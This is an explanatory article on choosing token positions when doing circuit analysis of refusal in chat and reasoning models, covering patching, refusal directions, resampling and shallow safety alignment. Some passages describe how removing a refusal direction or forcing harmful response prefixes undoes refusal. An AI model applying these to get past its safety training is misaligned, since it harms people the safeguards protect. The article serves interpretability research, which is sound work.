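# Choosing token positions for circuit analysis of behaviours that unfold across generation

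## Circuits, token positions and behaviours with no single answer token

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining how a language model produces a particular behaviour. The analyst treats the model as a network of small components, changes some of them while the model runs, and works out which ones the behaviour depends on. Those components and the connections between them form a *circuit*. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers developed circuit analysis mostly on tasks where the right answer is a single word.

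Many behaviours that matter for safety, however, unfold over a sentence or several paragraphs. These include refusing a request, flattering the user (sycophancy), keeping up a positive or negative tone (sentiment) and expressing a belief. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special markers, and they compute a separate set of internal values at every token. Anyone analysing refusal therefore has to choose which tokens to measure it at and which to intervene at, and different choices can produce different circuits.

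### Computation at every position

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model receives a sequence of tokens and turns each one into a vector. The token's place in the sequence is its *position*. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*, and they call the internal values of a run its *activations*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next layer at position $i$ as

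$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) at position $i$ uses only the vector at that position. Attention uses the vectors at positions 1 to $i$, so only attention can move information between tokens. A *causal mask* blocks attention to later tokens, so an activation at position 5 does not depend on the token at position 6 or any token after it, including those the model has yet to generate. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel and can draw on different positions.

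After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The logits at position $i$ therefore score candidates for the token at position $i+1$, an offset that often confuses people. To generate text, the software uses the probabilities at the final position to pick a token (the most probable one, under greedy decoding), appends it and runs the model again. Chat works the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that a conversation reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens to continue.

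### Patching and its gradient shortcut

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the effect on the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The analyst runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved value. If the model shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The comparison leaves out whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the grammar.

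Let $x$ be the prompt whose run the analyst overwrites and $x'$ the prompt that supplies the replacement. Let $a$ be an activation, $a'$ its value on $x'$, and $m$ a number that measures the behaviour. The *indirect effect* of the activation is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x \mid a \leftarrow a'\big) - m(x).$$

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies refusal with a harmful instruction as $x$, a harmless one as $x'$ and the probability of compliance as $m$. A large indirect effect then means that the patched activation strongly influences whether the model complies.

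Patching an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not (*denoising*) tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction (*noising*) tests whether the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can disagree. If the behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A alone will not bring it back, while damaging either one breaks it. If either A or B is enough, damaging only one changes nothing. Likewise, if two tokens each carry enough information to trigger a refusal, noising them one at a time will make both look irrelevant.

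Patching needs a fresh run for every activation it tests, and the number grows quickly. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, already has 32,491 connections between components. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed an estimate that covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution patching* assumes that the metric responds linearly to small changes, and multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the metric:

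$$\mathrm{IE}(a) \approx (a' - a)^{\top}\, \nabla_a\, m(x).$$

The approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. This is a problem for questions about position, because swapping the whole residual stream at one token is the most direct way to learn what that token carries. Real patching is practical there, however, since a full sweep of a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 16 tokens takes 512 patched runs, one for each layer and token.

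*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies the same estimate to an *edge*, the connection from the output of component $u$ to the input of a later component $v$. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a fairly weak correlation between individual EAP scores and the true patching effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. One source of error is a flat gradient. If the metric barely changes with small changes around $x$ but changes a lot under the full swap, EAP gives an important edge a score near zero.

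Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method is EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the output of $u$ on the two prompts, and $e$ and $e'$ the prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. With $K$ steps, the score of an edge is

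$$\mathrm{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{K}(e - e')\right).$$

Hanna and colleagues use $K = 5$. Blending two prompts this way requires them to line up token for token, which is easy to arrange for template sentences but harder for ordinary requests.

### Circuits and faithfulness

The edge scores are raw material. To obtain a circuit, the analyst averages them over a dataset and keeps the smallest set of high-scoring edges that still reproduces the behaviour when every other edge carries its value from the counterfactual run. The measure of success is *faithfulness*. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

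$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone recovers the whole behavioural difference, and 0 means that it recovers none of it. Analysts commonly accept a circuit at 0.8 or 0.85. In most automatic methods an edge is either in the circuit at every position or out of it at every position, although Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, score each position separately.

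To compare methods rather than single circuits, MIB also measures the area between $f$ and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so that 0 is a perfect result. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports this area for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the name task described below as 0.72 for random scores, 0.15 for plain EAP, 0.02 for EAP-IG and 0.01 for the best new entry. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP, a later replacement for the gradient step, scored best on three of five MIB tasks with Llama 3.1. EAP-IG is thus no longer the best method everywhere, but it remains a strong one, and it is the one that recent work on refusal has adapted.

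All these results come from name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, where the answer is short and fixed in advance. Mueller and colleagues note that the metric, like the counterfactual prompt, defines the task. The metric $m$ also depends on a token position, because researchers must choose which position's logits to use. This choice is easy to overlook on the benchmark tasks because only one position makes sense.

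### Why "Mary" against "John" is easy

The standard example is *indirect object identification*. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Their metric is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

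The behaviour takes only one token, so the readout position has to be the final "to", whose logits score the next word. Researchers build their datasets to keep the answer to one token. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives ease of scoring a one-token answer as one reason for choosing the task.

With the readout fixed, patching can show how information reaches it. Nanda changed only the name just before "gave", from "John" to "Mary", and patched the residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers, only the patch at that position altered the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved directly to the final token. Wang and colleagues found a circuit that accounts for this. Some heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. Others, active at "to", use that signal to steer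 attention away from "John". A last group, also at "to", copies the remaining name into the output. The circuit has 26 heads, each tied to particular positions, and these head-position pairs make up 1.1% of the total.

When the answer is a single token, the evidence is also concentrated at one position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) split EAP-IG scores by position on prompts containing a repeated passage, and found that 64 to 74% of the total, depending on the model, fell on the position that predicts the answer. An analyst who looks mainly at that position will miss relatively little.

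### What refusal lacks

Refusal has no single answer token. To count refusals, Arditi and colleagues searched for any of twelve phrases anywhere in each response, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I am unable to". This method catches only stock refusals and doesn't measure whether the rest of the response is harmful or even coherent, so they added a second model to judge that. Wording also varies between models. In their study, the Gemma models typically began refusals with "I cannot" and the Qwen models with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

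*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) treats refusal as a one-token behaviour by taking the logit of the most probable refusal token minus that of the most probable compliance token. This difference can serve as the metric for patching, but it measures only how a response opens. A model can begin politely and decline two sentences later, or begin with an apology and then help.

When analysts score more of the response, they have to separate refusal itself from other influences, because the words after "I cannot" also depend a good deal on grammar and the topic of the request. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) observe that existing circuit discovery works on single-token tasks, so they had to extend it for generated refusals.

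The decision to refuse may also come before any of these words. The model has processed the entire request by the time it produces its first token, and there is evidence that refusal develops at the formatting tokens between the request and the response. If so, much of the computation behind a visible refusal occurs before the response begins.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow averages scores over a dataset, which assumes that the model uses the same mechanism for every example. This assumption is fairly safe for sentences built from a template, but it needs checking when the dataset mixes refusals of fraud, malware and medical questions and the wording of the refusals varies.

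### One request, numbered

A chat model receives a user's text inside a *chat template*, which adds markers that show who is speaking. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page gives the template for Llama 3 with the question "What is France's capital?" The table numbers the tokens in this example, adds a plausible response, and replaces angle brackets and other code with descriptions.

| Position | Counted from the end of the prompt | Token | Region |
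|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 | marker: start of text | template before the instruction |
| 2 | −15 | marker: role header opens | template before the instruction |
| 3 | −14 | "user" | template before the instruction |
| 4 | −13 | marker: role header closes | template before the instruction |
| 5 | −12 | blank line | template before the instruction |
| 6 | −11 | "What" | instruction |
| 7 | −10 | "is" | instruction |
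| 8 | −9 | "France" | instruction |
| 9 | −8 | "'s" | instruction |
| 10 | −7 | "capital" | instruction |
| 11 | −6 | "?" | instruction: **last instruction token** |
| 12 | −5 | marker: end of turn | post-instruction token |
| 13 | −4 | marker: role header opens | post-instruction token |
| 14 | −3 | "assistant" | post-instruction token |
| 15 | −2 | marker: role header closes | post-instruction token |
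| 16 | −1 | blank line | post-instruction token: **last prompt token** |
| 17 | | "The" | **first response token** |
| 18 | | "capital" | response |
| 19–23 | | "of", "France", "is", "Paris", "." | response |

The *post-instruction tokens*, also called the template region, are positions 12 to 16. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention at these positions can draw on the whole instruction. The model scores candidates for its first word at position 16, the last prompt token.

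Positions 1 to 5 are also template tokens, but they carry no information about the request. The causal mask prevents them from attending to positions 6 to 11, so their activations are the same whether the user asks about France or explosives. Leong and colleagues therefore exclude them from their analysis. In masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text, attention runs in both directions, so tokens before the instruction can carry information about it. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) accordingly indexes the tokens before the instruction as well as those after it.

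Researchers usually count positions in the template region backwards from the end of the prompt, because counts from the start change with the length of the question. A template token at position 12 here would be at position 40 after a longer question, while the end-of-turn marker would be at −5 in both prompts. Comparing the instructions themselves position by position takes more work. Leong and colleagues paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same token length, and built a separate dataset for each model because the models split text into tokens differently.

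Even position −5 is not safe to reuse across model families. The Llama-2 template closes the instruction with little more than a bracketed tag, and Hugging Face's guide shows two models fine-tuned from the same base that use different markers. Software settings can also change the positions. In Hugging Face's library, a separate option controls whether the template adds the assistant header. Without that header, this prompt would end at position 12, and "the last prompt token" would refer to a different token without any warning. Adding the start-of-text marker twice, another mistake the guide warns about, shifts every position counted from the start by one.

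### Readout, intervention and extraction are separate choices

A phrase such as "we analysed refusal at the last token" can mean at least three things.

The *readout position* is where the analyst scores the behaviour. Reading out at position 16 means using the logits for the first response token. A readout can also cover many positions, or use a judgement of the finished text instead of logits.

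The *intervention position* is where the analyst replaces, removes or adds to activations.

The *extraction position* arises only when the analyst first estimates a direction from activations. The best-known case is the *refusal direction*. Arditi and colleagues average the residual stream over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, at one layer and one position, and subtract:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)},$$

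with $\mu$ for the harmful mean and $\nu$ for the harmless one. Adding the vector, $x \leftarrow x + r$, induces refusal. Removing its component, $x \leftarrow x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$ with $\hat{r}$ scaled to length 1, suppresses refusal.

Published studies combine the three quite differently. In terms of the numbered example:

| Study and model | Extraction | Intervention | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
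| Arditi and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | 12 | every position, prompt and response | 16 for screening, the generated text for the main results |
| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | every position, prompt and response | 16 and each response position after it |
| Leong and colleagues, patching | none | the instruction or the template region | probability of compliance |

The extraction, intervention and readout settings can be changed independently. Suppose an analyst extracts a direction at position 12, adds it at every position and reads the logits at position 16. Extracting at position 16 instead gives a different vector but leaves the intervention and readout unchanged. Adding the original vector only at position 16, with the same readout, tests whether a late intervention is enough. Judging the full response instead of the logits at position 16 keeps the vector and intervention the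 same, and can reveal cases where the model opens with "I" but still answers the question.

The causal mask limits this freedom, because an intervention at position 17 cannot affect a readout at position 16. But a position that yields no direction can still be used for intervention. At positions 1 to 5, the harmful and harmless means coincide, so the extracted refusal direction is exactly zero. A vector taken from position 12 and added at position 3 can still affect every later token that attends to position 3.

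Confusing the position a direction is extracted from, the positions where it is removed and the position where refusal is measured leads to wrong conclusions about where refusal happens. Arditi and colleagues took candidate directions from every layer and post-instruction position, removed each one at all positions, and measured refusal at the last prompt token. For Llama-3 8B, the best direction came from position −5, the end-of-turn marker. This result identifies a vector that works well under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the model decides to refuse at that marker. Testing whether the activation at a given position, such as position 12, is necessary requires intervening at that position.

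Readouts beyond the first response token depend on which text the model is continuing. Under *free generation*, the model writes its own response while the intervention is active, and two runs soon stop matching. For example, Meta's sample answer to the question about France opens with "Bonjour!", so "Paris" comes later than in the table, and comparing the two runs at position 21 would compare unrelated predictions. *Teacher forcing* avoids this by feeding the model a fixed response token by token, whatever it would have written itself. Cheng and colleagues do this with responses generated in advance, which lets them compare steered and unsteered predictions at every position, but one of the two runs is then scored on words it might never have produced.

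## Finding out when the behaviour is decided

Before choosing a readout position, an analyst needs to know when the outcome becomes fixed. Suppose a model refuses a request in half of its samples and complies in the other half. Its activations at the last prompt token are identical in all runs, because the prompt is the same and the model has not yet sampled anything. No score at that position can separate refusals from compliances. The difference comes from tokens the model samples later, so the readout has to come after those tokens. If the model refuses in every sample, reading at the last prompt token is at least possible.

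### Fixing a prefix and resampling

The basic test needs no access to activations. Take one response that the model has written, keep only its first few tokens or sentences, and let the model write the rest again many times. Judge each finished text as a refusal or not, then lengthen the prefix and repeat. For a prompt $x$, an original response $y$ and $S$ new continuations $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(S)}$, the estimated refusal rate at position $t$ is

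$$\hat r(t) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R\big(x,\, y_{<t},\, z^{(s)}\big),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The analyst plots $\hat r(t)$ against the length of the prefix. A jump marks a passage that changed the outcome, and once the curve stays near 0 or 1 the outcome is settled.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a finer version that works token by token. At each position, it tries every probable alternative token separately, samples continuations from each, and weights the outcomes by the probabilities of the alternatives. A *forking token* is one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. This takes more compute, but it identifies the particular word that would have led to a different outcome.

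The main practical problem is noise. With $S$ continuations and a true rate of $r$, the standard error of the estimated rate is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/S}$. When the true rate is 50%, that is 16 percentage points for ten continuations and 5 for a hundred. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this scaling on multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. With 1,000 continuations per token, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks, so most of the wiggles in a curve estimated from few continuations are sampling noise.

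The other problem is compute, since the dataset of 100 questions took 1.77 billion tokens. Resampling only every few tokens uses less compute but makes the estimates near forks less accurate. With 30 continuations per position, the error near forks rose from 0.07 at a spacing of 4 tokens to 0.16 at a spacing of 16, where the analysis had in effect missed the fork. Bigelow and colleagues also smooth the curve between detected jumps, which gives much better estimates from small samples, although it did slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks. They did not test refusals or other open-ended outcomes. A cautious analyst might first resample every few tokens, then resample every token around any jump that appears.

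In an invented example, a user asks a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, "How do I open a padlock without the key?" The analyst takes one of the model's reasoning traces, cuts it after each sentence and samples 20 continuations from each prefix.

| Text held fixed (invented data) | Refusals out of 20 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 11 | 55% |
| + "The user wants to open a padlock without its key." | 12 | 60% |
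| + "They have probably just lost the key." | 3 | 15% |
| + "I can suggest a locksmith or bolt cutters." | 1 | 5% |
| + the rest of the reasoning | 0 | 0% |

The rise from 55% to 60% is well within the noise. The fall from 60% to 15% is about three times its standard error, so the second sentence probably changed the outcome. An analyst who wants to explain why this response complied should read out after that sentence. Reading out at the last prompt token could still help with other questions, such as why this prompt draws more refusals than another.

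The curve describes one original response, and another response to the same prompt might have turned towards refusal at a different sentence. The curve also depends on the sampling settings. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refuse under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. On average, only 91.9% of the responses were still coherent refusals. A prompt whose outcome looks settled at a low temperature can therefore look open at a high one, so it makes sense to sample at the temperature people use with the model.

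If the curve is flat because the model refuses every time with only the prompt fixed, then chance in the sampling doesn't affect the outcome. But the model still may not have worked out the refusal by the last prompt token, because every trace might reach the same conclusion through its own reasoning.

### Models that answer straight away

When a chat model without a reasoning stage refuses, it usually does so in its first few words. Howard and colleagues examined 8,512 greedy refusals from their seven models, with reasoning switched off where a model offered it. Only 31 opened as if complying and declined later, and in those the decline began a median of 22 tokens into the response.

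The best-known account of this pattern is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared safety-trained chat models with their base models. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing the base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had no safety training. Base models are trained on plenty of text in which a refusal, once begun, continues.

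They then measured how far safety training had changed the next-token probabilities at each position. They fed both models the same harmful answer $y$ and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The results of a prefix test were consistent with this. As Qi and colleagues fixed more tokens at the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. They called this pattern *shallow safety alignment*.

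For circuit analysis, the result supports looking near the start of the response in models of that generation. It shows where training changed the output, but not where in the prompt the model does the underlying computation. Shallowness is also not inevitable, since Qi and colleagues extended the effect further into the response by training on responses that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal.

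*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) takes this further by changing the training schedule. Over the first 128 positions, its method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The difference extended beyond the opening. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under the standard method. An analyst studying a model trained this way has less reason to assume that the behaviour is decided at the first token.

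*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for safety-related information partway through a response by inserting the chat template's assistant header there. A linear classifier detected harmful content far better from the activations at the inserted tokens than from those at the last ordinary response token. A weak signal at ordinary response tokens may therefore be due to a poor choice of position rather than a lack of information in the model.

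*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured two signals, harmfulness and refusal, before and during the response. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each signal, the paper estimated one direction at prompt positions and another from activations averaged over the first 32 response tokens. When a harmful prompt succeeded, at least one signal was weak before the response began. Both could return during the harmful answer, strongly for some kinds of prompt and more weakly for others, but the model kept writing it.

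Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal returned too late to redirect the response. But they averaged the signal over 32 tokens, which hides when it changed within that span, so the timing is less certain than they suggest. Their response-side refusal direction also comes from subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so it may partly track the text's subject matter. Even so, an analyst who finds a strong refusal signal at response position 20 cannot assume that the response is a refusal. Resampling from that position would show whether the outcome was still open there.

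### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its response, so the outcome has far more opportunities to change. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) applies prefix-fixing to four open models. Three of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, are *distilled*, meaning they learned largely by imitating a bigger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety policies.

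In the first experiment, the researchers sampled five reasoning traces for each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, then five final responses for each trace. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) without seeing the reasoning. If the trace influences the outcome, the scores should vary less among responses that share a trace than among all 25 responses to the prompt.

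| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the variation in the two DeepSeek models and nearly removed it in GPT-OSS-20B. These averages overstate the effect somewhat, because a standard deviation over five scores tends to be lower than one over 25 scores from the same source. The bias is worst when one outcome is rare. If every response had an independent 5% chance of complying, regardless of the trace, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.18 over 25 responses and 0.09 over five.

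Individual prompts give firmer evidence. On a request about identity theft, five traces from the Llama-based DeepSeek model had mean scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the ten responses sampled from each trace all agreed. Chance variation between responses is very unlikely to have produced this pattern, so the trace, not the prompt alone, determined the outcome for this prompt.

To see where in the trace this happened, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after each sentence and sampled ten continuations per prefix. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different traces led to opposite but consistent outcomes. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the variation dropped sharply early in the trace and often disappeared after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually. Neither pattern describes a typical prompt, because the selection excluded requests that a model always refuses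 or always answers.

The early drop led them to test opening sentences directly, by giving the Llama-based model one opening at a time and sampling 15 continuations. One prompt asked for eight insulting comments about a classmate. After an opening that began "Okay, so the user is asking for help", the model refused every time, with a mean compliance score of 0.00. After one that began "Okay, so I need to come up with some comments", it nearly always complied, with a mean of 0.99. The same two sentences gave 0.00 and 0.93 in the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. Some other openings did not settle the outcome, including one with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.50.

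In many of the examples, openings that describe someone making a request led to refusal, and openings that take on the task led to compliance. The pattern has exceptions, and the researchers did not test it separately. They suggest that the two models inherited the association from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test the teacher or try openings in the other direction. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B is hard to interpret because that model differs in both size and training.

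A last experiment extracted refusal directions from these models by averaging activations over either the template tokens at the end of the prompt or the whole trace. Removing the direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%. Wherever the direction is extracted, refusal in these models doesn't seem to depend on it as cleanly as in ordinary chat models.

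### Why the first token misleads

Both openings in the classmate example start with "Okay". Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *First Token Matters*, where they sampled widely from the two DeepSeek models. The vast majority of responses to harmful prompts began with an affirmative token such as "Okay" or "Alright", including those where the model eventually refused. In one example, the final layer gave "Okay" a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, leaving almost nothing for "I", which would begin "I'm sorry".

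A first-token refusal score, such as the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Okay", would therefore record compliance in nearly every case. It would also be useless as a patching metric, because it barely differs between runs that end in refusal and runs that don't. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with EAP-IG, which needs pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest. They instead ran it on ordinary chat models from the same families, with the logits of "Sure" and "I" as the target, and applied the resulting refusal vectors to the reasoning models. Steering along those vectors changed how often the reasoning models gave harmful responses, which supports the transfer but doesn't show that the two kinds of model share a whole circuit.

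Using these vectors, they compared the strength of the refusal signal at successive positions. On harmful prompts, the signal in the reasoning models stayed fairly close to that in their chat counterparts across the prompt, then dropped sharply at the first generated token. The Llama-based model showed a similar drop on harmless prompts, so part of the drop probably comes from the tendency to start responses with "Okay".

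Forcing the first token of the trace to be "Safety" cut the rate of harmful responses on the StrongREJECT prompts from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based one. The start of the trace is therefore a good place to intervene, but it is a poor readout position because the token the model normally produces there is nearly the same whatever happens later. A safer readout position is the final response, or a point in the trace where resampling has shown that the outcome is settled.

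### Readings from inside the model

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so researchers may want to measure activations instead. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict refusal at every position of the prompt and the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, levelled off, and then fell abruptly at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no such fall.

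This conflicts with the findings of Yang and colleagues, although both groups studied DeepSeek's Llama-based 8B and Qwen-based 7B models. The refusal signal collapsed at the first token of the reasoning in one measurement but persisted until the last few tokens in the other. Resampling on the Llama-based model often placed the change within the first sentence, at least for the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected.

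The training data may explain some of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues took their examples of refusal from harmful prompts and their examples of compliance from ordinary conversations. A probe trained on that contrast can do well by detecting a harmful topic, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning might mean only that the text is still about something harmful. Some causal evidence does support the late drop. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score at that point, brought the rate of harmful responses below 10%. Those heads are worth studying, but the result doesn't establish that the outcome was undecided until the end of the reasoning.

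Other readings compare layers at one position. The *logit lens* takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and converts it into token scores as if it came from the last layer. In an appendix, Howard and colleagues apply it to 17 refusals by the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which begin "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of them at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23.

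Howard and colleagues say that the result "does not identify a causal refusal decision point", so it does not show that the model decides to refuse at around layer 22. They took the reading at the position that predicts "sorry", after the model had already produced "I'm". The reading therefore shows the layers at which one word of the refusal becomes the leading candidate. The model may represent the refusal earlier in a form that does not resemble any particular word.

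In the same study, a linear classifier using only the activation at the last prompt token predicted whether the greedy response would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 across the seven models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so this is close to perfect. The information was therefore present before the first word of the response. Patching at that position can test whether the model uses it to refuse.

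## Measuring at the last prompt token

The most common way to score refusal in a circuit analysis is to read the logits at the last prompt token (position 16 in the numbered example), where a model about to refuse should favour words that open refusals. This takes one forward pass without generating any text, which saves a lot of compute when patching. A sweep of 512 patches on 100 prompts takes 51,200 forward passes. Letting the model write up to 512 tokens after each patch could take 26 million generation steps.

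The logits also change smoothly with the activations, so they provide the gradients that attribution patching and EAP-IG need. A judge's yes-or-no verdict on a finished text has no useful gradient. To gain speed and gradients, the analyst assumes that the first word represents the whole response.

### Three scores

The simplest score is a logit difference between one refusing and one complying word, for example

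$$m_{\text{diff}} = z_{\text{Sorry}} - z_{\text{Sure}} = \log p_{\text{Sorry}} - \log p_{\text{Sure}},$$

where $z$ is a logit and $p$ the matching probability. The two forms are equal because the model divides both probabilities by the same total.

A second score adds up the probabilities of several refusal openings. Arditi and colleagues choose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of first tokens for each model family and take the log-odds:

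$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad m_{\text{odds}} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

The set of refusal tokens is "I" for Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and "I" and "As" for Qwen. The metric is the log-odds of refusal because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. The slope of $P_{\text{refusal}}$ with respect to the log-odds is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.21 at a probability of 0.7 but 0.001 at 0.999. If the metric were the raw probability, attribution patching would therefore have almost no gradient to use when a model refuses confidently.

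The third score stops before the output. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer $l$ and the last prompt token $T$, and measures its component along the refusal direction:

$$m_{\text{proj}} = \hat r^{\top} x_T^{(l)}.$$

The projection score doesn't depend on any particular word, but it has no natural zero. An analyst can interpret a projection of 12 only by comparing it with the projections of other prompts, whereas a log-odds of 0 means an even chance of a refusal opening.

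The first two scores can disagree. In this invented example, a patch moves probability from "I" to "Here":

| First token (invented data) | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "As" | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "Sorry" | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "Here" | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| "Sure" | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **"Sorry" minus "Sure"** | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| **Log-odds of "I", "As" or "Sorry"** | 0.85 | −0.85 |

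The logit difference is $\log(0.04/0.08) = -0.69$ in both columns, so it wrongly indicates compliance before the patch and doesn't reflect the patch's effect. The log-odds do reflect it, falling from $\log(0.70/0.30)$ to $\log(0.30/0.70)$. The example is plausible. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one benchmark began "I'm sorry, but I", where the first token is "I" and "sorry" comes later.

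One way to avoid choosing tokens by hand is to compare whole next-token distributions. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which searches for a refusal circuit with EAP-IG, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distribution at the last prompt token with that of the refusing run. This comparison includes every token in the vocabulary, but it also counts changes unrelated to refusal, such as a switch from "I" to "As". It also requires integrated gradients, because the divergence is at its minimum on the refusing run and its gradient there is zero. Plain EAP from that run would therefore score every edge as zero.

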